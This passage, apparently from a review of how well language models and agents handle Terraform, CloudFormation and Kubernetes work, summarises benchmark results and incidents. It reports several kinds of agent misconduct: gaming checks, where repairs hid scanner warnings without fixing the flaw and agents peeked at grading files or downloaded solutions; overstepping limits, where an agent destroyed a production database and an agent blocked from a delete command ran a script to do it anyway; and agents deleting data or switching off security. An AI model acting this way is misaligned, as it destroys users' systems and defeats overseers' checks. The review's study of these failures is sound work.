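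Each task has a description in plain English and rules that an expert wrote to capture what the user wanted. The evaluators run `terraform plan` on the model's answer, and a rejected plan counts as a failure. Otherwise, a program checks the plan against the rules. For example, one description asks for a database proxy with a limit on connection time, and the rules require that a proxy exists and that its limit is between 1,800 and 3,600 seconds. The evaluators never deploy anything, so the test covers syntax, the plan and part of the user's intent. Some rules are loose. When a task needs a role that grants permissions, the program checks that the role exists and isn't empty, but not what it permits.

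The result shows that GPT-4 was unreliable at writing Terraform from memory. It is much weaker evidence that the cause was a shortage of public Terraform code, for several reasons:

- The tasks are larger. More than half need over four resources and 42 lines, whereas a HumanEval answer is a single short function.
- AWS has more than 200 services, each with its own options, and GPT-4 could not look any of them up. Most engineers write Terraform with the documentation open.
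- The descriptions leave choices open, and any choice that the rules don't allow for counts as wrong.

Some kinds of help raised GPT-4's score, but not enough to make it dependable. It reached 31.12% when it could see Terraform's errors and try again, and 36.70% when it received relevant passages from the documentation. Three worked examples in the prompt lowered its score to 10.64%. Kon and colleagues suspect that the services are too varied for a few examples to help. All the scores in this part of the test are multiples of 1/376, so the researchers probably used 376 of the 458 tasks, and the comparison with 19.36% is only approximate.

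### The same tasks with newer models

The most useful follow-up is by Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, who updated 186 of the tasks for the current version of Terraform's AWS software and corrected faulty rules. The study also records the level at which each answer failed:

| Model and help | Solved | Invalid syntax | Rejected plan | Broke a rule |
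|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 41.4% | 76 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4, one attempt | 62.4% | 28 | 14 | 28 |
| GPT-4o with documentation | 70.4% | 27 | 19 | 9 |
| GPT-4o with documentation and up to three retries | 84.4% | 8 | 7 | 14 |
| The same, with the rules in the prompt | 93.0% | 1 | 9 | 3 |

GPT-4o with documentation beat the much newer GPT-5.4 without it. Documentation removed about two thirds of GPT-4o's syntax failures, most of which came from arguments that don't exist. Retries removed most of the rest, so the two kinds of help complement each other, as they did in the tests of Cangjie. Invented arguments were still the main problem for a small open-weight model after three retries.

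Most of GPT-4o's 29 remaining failures come from flaws in the test. In 11 of them, a rule required a particular label, such as "example" for a storage bucket, that the task description never mentioned. Jouini traces three more to faulty rules and up to seven to a file that the test didn't supply. That leaves about eight failures, or 4% of the tasks. If the original rules had similar flaws, some of GPT-4's failures in 2024 were also unfair, but those flaws can't explain most of its 81% failure rate.

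Permissions were the weakest area. With documentation and retries, GPT-4o solved 14 of 25 tasks centred on AWS's permission system and 18 of 19 on ordinary databases. A permission policy is a small document in another format inside the Terraform file, and it must refer correctly to several other resources.

There seem to be no published Terraform results for Claude Fable 5.2, the GPT-6 models or Gemini 4. Nobody seems to have tested GPT-5.4 on these tasks with documentation and retries either, which is closer to how people use it. Models have improved since GPT-4, and *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code* (Hase, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that 2025 models wrote more valid code and came closer to what users wanted. But the original tasks and their solutions have been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on them.

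### Templates that had to deploy

A plan can't predict everything that will happen in a real account. To measure this, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, used CloudFormation, AWS's own counterpart to Terraform. CloudFormation puts everything that a template creates into one group, which the researchers could delete after each trial. A failed Terraform deployment can leave half-finished resources behind, so repeating it hundreds of times is laborious. (Kubernetes is easier still, because an evaluator can run a whole cluster on one machine.)

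The benchmark has 153 tasks, and the reference templates average 155 lines, compared with 42 in *IaC-Eval*. The researchers checked each template's format and its arguments, and then deployed it to an empty AWS account. After a failure, the model first learned only which check had failed. If it failed again, it received the full error message. The table gives the share of tasks for which the model had produced a working deployment within a given number of attempts:

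| Model | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.2% | 64.9% | 91.6% | 95.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.8% | 66.7% | 86.9% | 92.8% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 39.0% | 66.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 55.2% |

Deployment was a much harder test than syntax. Of the templates that passed the syntax checks, 42.7% failed to deploy.

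The most common error, 14.7% of the total, was a template that required a value nobody had supplied, such as the name of an existing login key. The deployment failed because the test account was empty and nobody was there to enter the value. An engineer with a working account would have typed in the name. Some of the first-attempt failures are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the template.

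With hints from a cloud engineer, all six models passed 90% within 25 attempts, and the two Claude models reached 98%. The engineer had the reference template while writing the hints, and some hints gave the exact line to add, so this part of the experiment mostly shows that the models could follow a correction.

The models got better at writing templates that deployed, but the templates often lacked the resources or settings that the user needed. On a sample of 51 tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared each model's last template with an expert's list of these requirements. On average, 58.8% of the templates had all the right resources, 40.5% had all the right settings, and 25.2% had both. The models could correct only the mistakes that produced an error, and AWS will create a database of the wrong size without reporting one.

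### Edits to existing projects

Most infrastructure work changes something that already exists. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks of this kind for the AWS Cloud Development Kit (CDK). Engineers use the CDK to describe infrastructure in an ordinary programming language, in this case Python, and it turns the program into a CloudFormation template. In one task, the model has to connect a web interface to an existing function and add an address called `items` that accepts new data. For each task, the model receives the whole project, 10 files on average, and the researchers test the resulting template without deploying it.

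The paper is from June 2026, but the newest models it tested are from spring 2025. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 34% in one attempt and averaged 28.8% when the test was repeated five times. OpenAI's o3 solved 23%.

A second attempt helped a lot. The researchers tried it with two kinds of feedback for each model. The basic kind gave only error messages and the number of tests passed and failed, and the full kind gave the complete test output:

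| Model | One attempt | Second attempt, basic feedback | Second attempt, full test output | Full output and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 32% | 52% | 56% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 41% | 40% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18% | 40% | 48% | 26% |

Tarasova and colleagues warn that the full output often contains the value that a test expected, so a model could copy the answer. Results with the basic feedback are a better guide to what an engineer would see. Documentation helped one Claude model but cut GPT-4.1's score nearly in half, whereas it helped every model that Kon and colleagues tested. One difference is that the CDK models already had the whole project and the test output in the prompt, so the extra pages may have been a distraction.

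These results suggest that knowledge of AWS matters more than knowledge of Terraform's grammar when models write cloud configuration. Models didn't do much better when they could write Python, and the most common mistake was using the wrong options for an AWS service. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks were different.

The test's ranking is less reliable because the models that ranked highest, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, also drafted most of the tasks, which human experts then selected and corrected.

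### Security

A configuration can do what the user asked and still be easy to attack. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) gave seven models 17 tasks from *IaC-Eval* in May 2026. Some prompts didn't mention security, some gave general security advice, and some listed the exact checks the configuration had to pass. Two scanners, Trivy and Checkov, searched the configurations for known weaknesses. A configuration counted as secure only if the scanner found nothing, though for Trivy the researchers ignored minor findings.

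| Model | Valid syntax | Plan accepted, of the valid ones | Passed Trivy, detailed prompt | Passed Checkov, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.4% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 75.6% | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 73.1% | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 77.8% | 81.6% | 0.8% | 0% |

(The paper calls the first model Claude Opus 4, but its list of settings gives the name of Opus 4.5.)

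When the prompt left out security, none of the four models produced a configuration that passed Checkov, and configurations from the three commercial models passed Trivy 11 times in total. So the models could meet many of the requirements but mostly did so only when asked. The most common reason for a rejected plan was again a value the user was supposed to fill in.

Checkov's standard is stricter than many projects need. Two of the checks that failed most often require a storage bucket to send event notifications and to copy its contents to another region. A team storing holiday photos can reasonably do without both. Trivy's results are probably closer to what a small team would care about, and Opus 4.5 did well on them when given detailed instructions.

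The results above don't show whether models do worse than people. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran the same three scanners on 634 templates written by people and 1,196 written by models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Large templates have fewer findings per resource than small ones, so Shaw compared templates of similar size. Templates written by models had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings per resource as those written by people. The gap was widest, at 4.9 times, for templates with a single resource, and too small to distinguish from chance for those with twenty or more.

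But 52 of the 100 prompts asked for something insecure, such as a server with its remote login open to the internet, and a model that complies isn't careless. Without those prompts, every model still had 2.4 to 4.2 times as many findings as the human authors, depending on the model and on how the prompts were sorted. The human templates came from three public collections of reference and production-style infrastructure, which may be tidier than what most companies write in private. I would trust the direction of the result more than its size.

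A model asked to repair the problems a scanner reports can remove the warning without fixing the weakness. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested such repairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, removed the reported finding in 83.3% of cases, but only 39.6% of the repaired files gave a valid plan. Many of the real projects wouldn't have produced a plan before the repair either, because parts of them were missing in the test environment. Of the 14 repairs to real projects that could be examined closely, 10 removed the warning but left the weakness in place. In a typical case, the model rearranged a permission policy so that the check no longer recognised it, but the policy still granted access to everything. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this at similar rates. Newer models may do better, but any agent told to make a scanner pass has the same incentive to satisfy the check.

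### A deleted production database

All these tests start from nothing or from a copy of a project's files, so the agent has no live system to damage. In practice, agents can damage live systems. In February 2026, Claude Code deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, a site that offers free online courses in data and machine learning, along with two and a half years of students' work. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the site and has taught Terraform in its courses, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026).

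Grigorev wanted to host a second website on AWS and decided to add it to the existing Terraform project, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised keeping the two separate. Grigorev overruled it and let it run Terraform without asking for permission at each step. The night went roughly like this:

1. Claude ran the plan and began to apply it. The plan listed a long series of new resources, because Grigorev had recently changed computers and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform assumed that nothing existed.
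2. Grigorev stopped the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. Claude began deleting them one by one with AWS's own command-line tool.
3. Grigorev copied an archive of the old Terraform folder to the new computer and told Claude about it. Claude unpacked the archive, which replaced the nearly empty state file with the real one. Grigorev didn't notice.
4. Claude proposed to finish the cleanup with `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that Terraform had created the resources. This sounded sensible, and Grigorev let it go ahead.

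The state file now listed the production system, so the command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the load balancers. The automatic backups were lost too, because by default Terraform has AWS delete them along with the database. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, and AWS found a copy that customers can't see. The database was back about 24 hours after the deletion, with 1,943,200 rows in one table.

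The configuration was valid and the command succeeded. The only failure was that Terraform destroyed resources Grigorev hadn't meant it to. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalls telling Claude that this was production and that it should delete only the new resources. Grigorev nevertheless takes the blame and says the real fault was a process that let an agent reach production at all. I think Claude deserves some of the blame, because it had unpacked the state file itself and so had the information to see that `destroy` now covered much more than the duplicates.

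Several safeguards would have changed the outcome, and Grigorev has since added most of them:

| Safeguard | What it would have done that night |
|---|---|
| State file in shared storage instead of on one computer | The first plan would have been short, with no duplicates to clean up |
| A person reads the list of deletions before approving | The production database would have been on the list |
| `prevent_destroy` in the database's configuration | Terraform would have refused the whole command |
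| Deletion protection in AWS | AWS would have kept the database, but other parts would have gone |
| A separate project for the new website | The agent would not have needed the production state file |
| Backups outside Terraform and the database service | The site would still have gone down, but Grigorev could have restored it alone |

An agent with enough access can undo some of these safeguards by deleting the `prevent_destroy` line or switching off deletion protection, and it would have a plausible reason to do so if it believed it was clearing up duplicates. Grigorev told Rootly about a post in which a coding agent, blocked from running a delete command, wrote a Python script that did the same thing. Giving the agent credentials that can't reach production is more reliable. Grigorev still uses one AWS account for everything, because separate accounts seemed like too much work for one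 person.

This single case doesn't show how often such things happen. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions with coding agents, describes another. A developer wanted users to be able to log in without passwords, and the agent repeatedly changed the Terraform entry for the store of user accounts in a way that made Terraform recreate the store. The developer wrote that this had destroyed existing users' data, and that a later change would have deleted the store again. As with the encryption edit, the words "forces replacement" in the plan reveal the problem. Terraform can export a plan in a form that a script can read, so a team can block every plan that contains a deletion until a person approves it. The team can also withhold the credentials for `apply` from the agent.

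## Kubernetes and running clusters

Terraform changes a system only when somebody runs it, whereas Kubernetes changes the system continuously, so its configuration files are only a starting point. A model can be good at writing those files and still be bad at diagnosing failures in a running system, and researchers mostly test the two abilities separately.

### How Kubernetes works

Kubernetes runs programs on a group of machines called a cluster. An engineer writes a manifest, usually a YAML file, that states what should be running, and sends it to the cluster with the command-line tool `kubectl`. Programs inside the cluster called controllers repeatedly compare the manifest with what exists and act on any difference. If the manifest specifies three copies of a web server and the machine running one of them fails, a controller starts another copy on a different machine.

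Three kinds of object matter here:

- A pod is one running copy of a program, packaged with the files it needs.
- A Deployment keeps a chosen number of identical pods running.
- A Service gives those pods one stable address, because each new pod gets a new address of its own.

Each pod carries labels, which are short tags, and a Service has a selector that specifies which labels to look for. The Service uses labels rather than a list of pod names because pods come and go.

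### A Service that matches no pod

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, broke a demonstration online shop in hundreds of ways to test how well models find faults. In one case the fault was in the part of the shop that calculates shipping costs. A simplified version of its configuration looks like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: apps/v1
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: shippingservice
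spec:
  replicas: 1
  selector:
    matchLabels:
      app: shippingservice
  template:
    metadata:
      labels:
        app: shippingservice
    spec:
      containers:
        - name: server
          image: example.com/shipping:1.4
---
apiVersion: v1
kind: Service
metadata:
  name: shippingservice
spec:
  selector:
    app: shipping_service
  ports:
    - port: 50051
```

The label on the pod has no underscore, but the Service's selector at the bottom has one. Both objects are valid, and `kubectl apply` reports that it created them. The Deployment requires one pod and has one. A separate controller looks for pods labelled `shipping_service`, finds none and records an empty list of addresses, which is correct for that selector. Kubernetes can't reject the file, because engineers often create a Service before its pods exist. But every request for a shipping cost now fails, so customers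 can't check out.

An agent with access to the cluster can find the fault with three commands (their output is shortened here):

```
$ kubectl get pods --show-labels
NAME                    READY   STATUS    LABELS
shippingservice-x2k4q   1/1     Running   app=shippingservice

$ kubectl get endpoints shippingservice
NAME              ENDPOINTS
shippingservice   <none>

$ kubectl get service shippingservice -o wide
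NAME              PORT(S)     SELECTOR
shippingservice   50051/TCP   app=shipping_service
```

The program is healthy, but the Service has nowhere to send requests because its selector doesn't match the label. Removing the underscore fixes the mismatch. The agent also has to correct the file, because otherwise the next `kubectl apply` would bring the fault back.

A careful reader could find this mistake without a cluster, since both objects are in one file. At a company, they may be in different repositories or generated by a template, or somebody may have changed the running Service by hand. The same failed checkout could also come from a crashed program, a wrong port or a network rule blocking the traffic. An agent can usually tell which of these is the cause by running a few commands, but not from knowing the syntax of a manifest.

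Agents inspect a cluster before changing it when they can. In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), 60–72% of the agents' actions were `kubectl` commands that only read the cluster, and agents ran about 19 to 28 of them before changing anything.

### Writing the configuration

The best recent evidence on writing manifests is *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, September 2026), which tested seven models on 136 tasks. Of these, 37 involve a single Docker image (a packaged program), 43 involve Compose (a simpler tool that runs several containers on one machine), and 56 involve Kubernetes on one machine. The agent writes new configuration in 66 tasks and repairs broken configuration in the other 70.

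Each task comes with a written request, the application's source code and a list of what the customer must be able to observe. One request is for a stock-keeping service that reports itself ready only while its database is reachable. The agent can run commands, read files, write files and submit, with a limit of 35 to 55 actions. The evaluators then collect the configuration files, delete everything the agent had running, and rebuild the system from the files alone, so repairs made only to the running system don't count.

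A submission has to pass four stages of automatic checks. Each model tried each task once, which gave 952 runs:

| Stage | What has to be true | Runs that failed here |
|---|---|---|
| Build | the configuration produces working images | 52 |
| Readiness | every part starts and stays up | 110 |
| Behaviour | the service answers correctly and alerts go off when they should | 97 |
| Conformance | the system meets the other rules, such as no passwords in plain text | 54 |
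| Solved | | 639 |

Readiness was the most common obstacle. Kubernetes decides whether a pod can receive traffic by sending it regular test requests, called probes, and the engineer chooses when they start and how long to wait. Ding and colleagues built applications that warm up slowly or connect to their database late so that copied settings would fail. A model can only find the right settings by reading the application's code or watching it start. Passing this stage doesn't prove much by itself, since a probe that always reports success also passed.

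The paper doesn't give success rates for Kubernetes alone. It groups the tasks by type of work, and judging by the task names, 46 of the 48 in the orchestration group use Kubernetes, so that column is a close substitute:

| Model | All tasks | Containers | Orchestration | Monitoring | New configuration | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.0% | 73.5% | 72.9% | 82.4% | 62.1% | 87.1% |
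| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.8% | 77.6% | 68.8% | 79.4% | 57.6% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.9% | 69.4% | 64.6% | 79.4% | 59.1% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.9% | 67.3% | 68.8% | 76.5% | 50.0% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.2% | 71.4% | 58.3% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.2% | 61.2% | 60.4% | 73.5% | 51.5% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.9% | 49.0% | 62.5% | 50.0% | 36.4% | 68.6% |

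The models did about as well on Kubernetes as on packaging a single program. They averaged 65.2% on orchestration tasks and 67.1% on container tasks, a difference too small to be meaningful with about 50 tasks in each group. Of the ten tasks that no model solved, seven were single-image tasks and three were Kubernetes tasks.

The gap between repairs and new configuration is much larger. Models averaged 82.0% on repairs and 51.3% on new configuration, and every model did better on repairs. The two groups contain different tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but the direction is unsurprising because a broken configuration is already mostly right. Submitting it unchanged earned 42% of the available credit on average, though it never counted as solved. Tang and colleagues saw something similar with build files, where agents did worst when they had to write new ones.

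These figures probably understate what the strongest models can do, because the test didn't include the most capable models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. In July, Ding and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 5 on a few earlier versions of the tasks. It solved 11 of the first 12, failing only a task whose description left out one step of the grading. It also solved four of the ten tasks that none of the seven models had solved. The researchers don't have a record of how they chose the 12 tasks, so the 11 successes aren't an estimate of its overall success rate. The limits on actions and time also matter, because about a third of the failed runs ended when the agent reached one of them.

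Ding and colleagues also asked a junior engineer, who deploys software for a living, to do 25 of the tasks by directing Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code. Together they solved 23, while the model working alone solved 18. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.125), and the model working alone had a simpler harness, so the engineer's help may not explain all of it.

In an early version, 58 of the 61 values that the hidden checks tested for also appeared in the task descriptions, so a script could solve the trial tasks by copying those values. The researchers rewrote the descriptions, and the same script no longer solves any tasks.

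### Finding the cause of a failure

Early results for agents were poor in site reliability engineering, the work of keeping clusters running. *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025) reported that agents using the best models of the time resolved 11.4% of its reliability scenarios.

In May 2026, IBM and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released a new version of IBM's ITBench benchmark. It has 59 Kubernetes incidents, and models try each one three times. The model gets a saved copy of the alerts, logs and configuration from an incident and has to name the objects that caused it. In one task, customers of a web shop see errors caused by a network rule called `frontend-block-all-ports`.

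An answer that misses any of the causes scores zero. Otherwise the score is the number of true causes divided by the number of objects named, so an answer that names the network rule and one object that isn't a cause scores 0.5. In Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *ITBench-AA* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* with 56.2%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was third with 52.5%.

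That is slow progress compared with coding benchmarks, but an average of 56.2% probably understates how often the model named every true cause. No attempt can score more than 1, so it must have done so in at least 56.2% of its attempts. The other lost points come from attempts where it also named false causes. The scoring has changed since 2025, so the rise from 11.4% doesn't measure improvement.

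Longer investigations didn't help. In May, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps per incident and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 steps and scored 30%. Models that kept investigating tended to add side effects of the fault, or the tool the evaluators had used to cause it, to their list of causes. Stopping very early may not help either. GPT-6 Astra took the fewest steps of any model on the November leaderboard, 12.9, and wasn't in the top three.

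Wang and colleagues ran a larger test of the same kind. They caused 754 faults in real clusters, checked that each had the intended effect, and recorded the output of the usual diagnostic commands. Agents then investigated the recordings, and a correct answer had to name both the faulty component and the type of fault. The best of eleven models, none of them a late-2026 frontier model, got 78% right in the online shop, which has 11 services, and 68% in a train-booking system with 41.

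In the train-booking system, GPT-5 solved 88% of the faults that the researchers had labelled easy, such as a program that can't start, and 89% of the medium ones, such as mismatched selectors, but none of the hard ones. The hard faults were slowdowns that the researchers had caused from outside, and the delay spread from one service to many others while every pod looked healthy.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the agents had gathered the evidence for their answers. GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis without complete evidence in 33.1% of the online shop cases. In one run on the shipping fault, for example, an agent saw that the Service had no addresses and that its selector was `app=shipping_service`, and correctly reported a mismatch. It had enough evidence to guess the fault but not to repair it, because it never looked at the pod's labels and so didn't know what the selector should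 be.

An agent's own commands can also mislead it. Some agents tested a connection on the wrong port, got a real error, and treated it as part of the incident.

The harness affected thoroughness more than accuracy. The open-weight model GLM-5.1 gathered complete evidence in 68% of the shop cases with a simple loop and in 83% with Codex, while its accuracy rose from 81% to 86%.

### Repairing a live cluster

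Clark and colleagues ran 90 problems on live clusters, three times each, because a recording can't be used to test whether an agent can fix a problem. The agent had to explain the cause and then repair the system. Another model judged the explanation against a checklist and agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 samples. Programs checked the repair by looking at the state of the system and whether users' requests succeeded.

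The table gives the share of runs that succeeded. For the last column, the researchers also caused brief, harmless disturbances elsewhere in the cluster, such as a pod that crashes and recovers.

| Agent | Cause found | System repaired | Both | Both, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
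| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Stratus, an agent built for this kind of work, was better at repairs than the general coding agents because it undoes a failed attempt before trying another. The general agents were better at explaining the cause of a problem, but used about twice as many tokens.

The disturbances made every agent worse at finding the cause. Agents tended to settle on the first thing that looked wrong. Sometimes they found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were investigating. Real clusters are full of small, unrelated problems, so tests in otherwise quiet clusters probably overstate how well agents find faults.

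Agents often repaired systems they had misunderstood. Without disturbances, Claude Code fixed the problem in 54% of the runs where its explanation was wrong. Some of these agents recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy, while others kept watching after a failed repair and worked out the cause later. Restarting a program, a common remedy, can hide a fault without removing it. Clark and colleagues report that a script that just kept restarting pods could pass 8 of 18 repair problems in the original ITBench, because it silenced the alerts.

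The agents did worst on 13 problems of a kind that earlier benchmarks lacked. One of them is a retry storm in a hotel-booking system:

1. The services wait only 50 milliseconds for a connection before giving up, and then retry up to 30 times.
2. The system is handling 3,000 requests a second, close to its limit.
3. The processors slow down briefly, and requests start to time out.
4. Each failed request produces up to 30 more, which keep the system overloaded after the processors have recovered.

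Agents usually found the retry settings, which are visible in the configuration, but none connected them with the shortage of processing power. Both are needed to explain the failure. When a faulty disk sometimes returned errors, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application every time and never suggested checking the disk.

The scores on this group are imprecise because it has only 13 problems, each run three times. Claude Code succeeded in 28.2% of runs in a cluster without disturbances and 48.7% with them. The disturbances are unlikely to have helped, so most of the 20-point gap is probably due to chance.

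The main argument for recordings, made by Wang and colleagues, is that the same fault can be worse in one live run than in the next, so two agents may not face the same problem. Clark and colleagues reply that reading a recording doesn't test the central skill of trying something and seeing how the system responds. Live clusters are better for judging whether to trust an agent with a cluster, though recordings are better for ranking models.

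### What agents leave behind

An agent that repairs a system once may not do so reliably. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 tasks, with three attempts at each. The tasks cover hardware, individual machines, systems spread over several machines and the applications on top. Examples include restoring a storage cluster and removing a dead database server. None of the tasks uses Kubernetes, so the results are only indirect evidence about it, but the work is similar because an agent has full control of a running system and has to fix it.

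| Agent and model | Average score | Perfect attempts, of 36 | Tasks with at least one perfect attempt, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | 28 | 10 |
| Cursor, Grok 4.5 | 84.3% | 27 | 10 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 83.1% | 26 | 9 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.5% | 13 | 6 |

The average score gives partial credit, so it makes the agents look more dependable than they are. Fable 5 left something undone in 8 of its 36 attempts. The number of tasks solved at least once isn't much use to an operator either, because an agent usually doesn't get three fresh attempts on a production system.

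Gao and colleagues sorted the checks by stage of work. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would survive something like a restart, and 38.9% of those on cleaning up afterwards. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks. In one, based on a real incident at a university computing centre, the agents had to mark the incident as closed as well as restore the service, and they did so in 1 of 54 attempts. Leaving an incident open is mostly a nuisance, but a network repair that disappears at the next restart is worse because it brings the outage back unexpectedly.

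Harmful actions were rare. A model reviewed the logs, which contained 16,511 commands, and flagged 27:

- 22 were attempts to look at the grading files. One agent ran the grading script, and another downloaded the published solution. These threaten the test's validity more than the system.
- 3 deleted data, such as a live copy of a database, to force a server to rejoin its group.
- 2 switched off a security feature on a seven-machine cluster to get around one faulty rule.

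The true number is probably higher, because logs existed for only 515 of the 648 attempts and an unflagged command wasn't necessarily safe. The list also leaves out damage from commands meant only to inspect something. In a database recovery task, opening the damaged database before copying its recovery file can destroy the data the agent is supposed to save, and this mistake occurred at least once in 13 of the 18 combinations.

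Even a few destructive commands matter when an agent can reach production, as the deletion of the DataTalks.Club database with Terraform showed. Kubernetes makes it fairly easy to reduce this risk. An administrator can give the agent an account that can read most of the cluster, except stored passwords, but cannot change anything. Most of an agent's work is reading, so it can still find the shipping fault and propose a corrected manifest for a person to review and apply.

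### Why accounts from practice are hard to interpret

Several open-source tools, including K8sGPT, HolmesGPT and Robusta, already use models to explain alerts or suggest repairs in real clusters. In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) consider these tools useful but put little trust in their accuracy figures. The figures usually come from whatever incidents happened to occur, with no comparison of how the same incidents would have gone without the model. Kubernetes repairs many failures itself, so an agent can easily get credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

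Odmark and colleagues ran into related problems when they tested whether an agent does better if it can read reports of past incidents. An apparent 19% improvement turned out to reflect which incidents were being compared, and early estimates from small samples were about three times too large. In a controlled test with 60 runs, the gain was 3.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

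They trace the difficulty to a difference between coding and operations. A coding agent can run a project's tests as often as it likes before anyone uses its code, but an engineer usually learns whether a cluster repair works by making it. Their solution is to save the state of the affected objects before each risky change, watch the service for a few seconds, and automatically undo the change if things get worse. After two such reversals in the same incident, the next attempt has to wait for a person.

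## How to weigh a user's report against a benchmark score

A programmer's report that a model is good at Go and useless at Bazel may well be true, but it leaves out nearly everything a reader would need to check it. Benchmark scores usually come with those details, though they can mislead too.

### What a useful report states

Six details largely determine how much such a report is worth:

| Detail | Why it matters |
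|---|---|
| Model and date | The best reported score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose from 43% to 96.6% in under two years |
| Harness | GPT-5.4 solved 2 of 80 Brainfuck problems in one attempt each without tools, and 79 as an agent |
| Task | Adding a missing dependency is far easier than moving a large project to Bazel |
| Number of tries | A model that usually succeeds will still fail sometimes |
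| How the user judged success | A build can pass and still hide an undeclared dependency |
| The user's skill in the tool | A newcomer to Bazel may not notice that the agent opened a private target to the whole repository |

A user's skill can make their report more or less favorable. An expert gives clearer instructions and notices more mistakes, but also has less to gain from help. When someone who can't read Go praises a model's Go code, the praise mostly shows that the program ran.

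A much better report would say that in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code, with permission to run Bazel, restored 9 of 12 deleted targets on the first try. It would also say that everything depending on those nine targets still built, and that an engineer with four years of Bazel experience had read the changes.

### A claim from April 2025

In April 2025, a commenter on an online forum argued that no chatbot, and no product built on one, could do the everyday work of a software engineer on a team, because that work depends on knowing a lot about a company's existing code, systems and business. The commenter's examples were fixing an error from a monitoring service, moving a Redis cache from DigitalOcean to AWS, adding a way to cancel a running scan, and adding some results to an internal benchmark.

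This report is better than most because it has a date, names one product (the coding agent Devin) and describes concrete tasks. But the commenter doesn't say which models they had tried, how many times, or what would have counted as success. Others in the discussion disagreed about the models of the time. One thought they could build small projects by themselves at about the level of a junior programmer, while another had found Claude 3.7 Sonnet hopeless on simple tasks at work, in both Cursor and Claude Code. Both accounts can be true, because a small new project needs much less background knowledge than a change to a company's existing system.

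The cache example would make a good test today. A researcher could set it up like this:

1. Build a small web shop on DigitalOcean that keeps its login sessions in Redis, with Terraform files for the servers and simulated customers using the site.
2. Give the agent a one-sentence request, the repository, and credentials for test accounts at both providers.
3. Check afterwards that the shop reads from and writes to the new cache, that customers stayed logged in, that the new cache isn't open to the internet, that the old one is gone, and that `terraform plan` lists no further changes.
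4. Add a nightly job in another repository that also uses the old cache, and don't mention it in the request.
5. Repeat the test with a note about the nightly job in the project's instructions.

The last two steps test the reason the commenter gave. If the agent breaks the nightly job only when the note is missing, it lacks information about the company, and a stronger model wouldn't necessarily help. If it breaks the job even with the note, the problem is something else.

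No published test seems to do exactly this. The closest is probably InfraBench, where Claude Fable 5 fully repaired running systems in most of its attempts. The claim that no AI product can do such tasks is almost certainly out of date for a well-documented project. It is much less clear whether an agent can do them dependably in a company where many of the relevant facts aren't written down.

### Why impressions of speed mislead

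Many user reports amount to a claim that the model saved or wasted time. The best evidence on how well people judge this comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The trial's 16 programmers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years.

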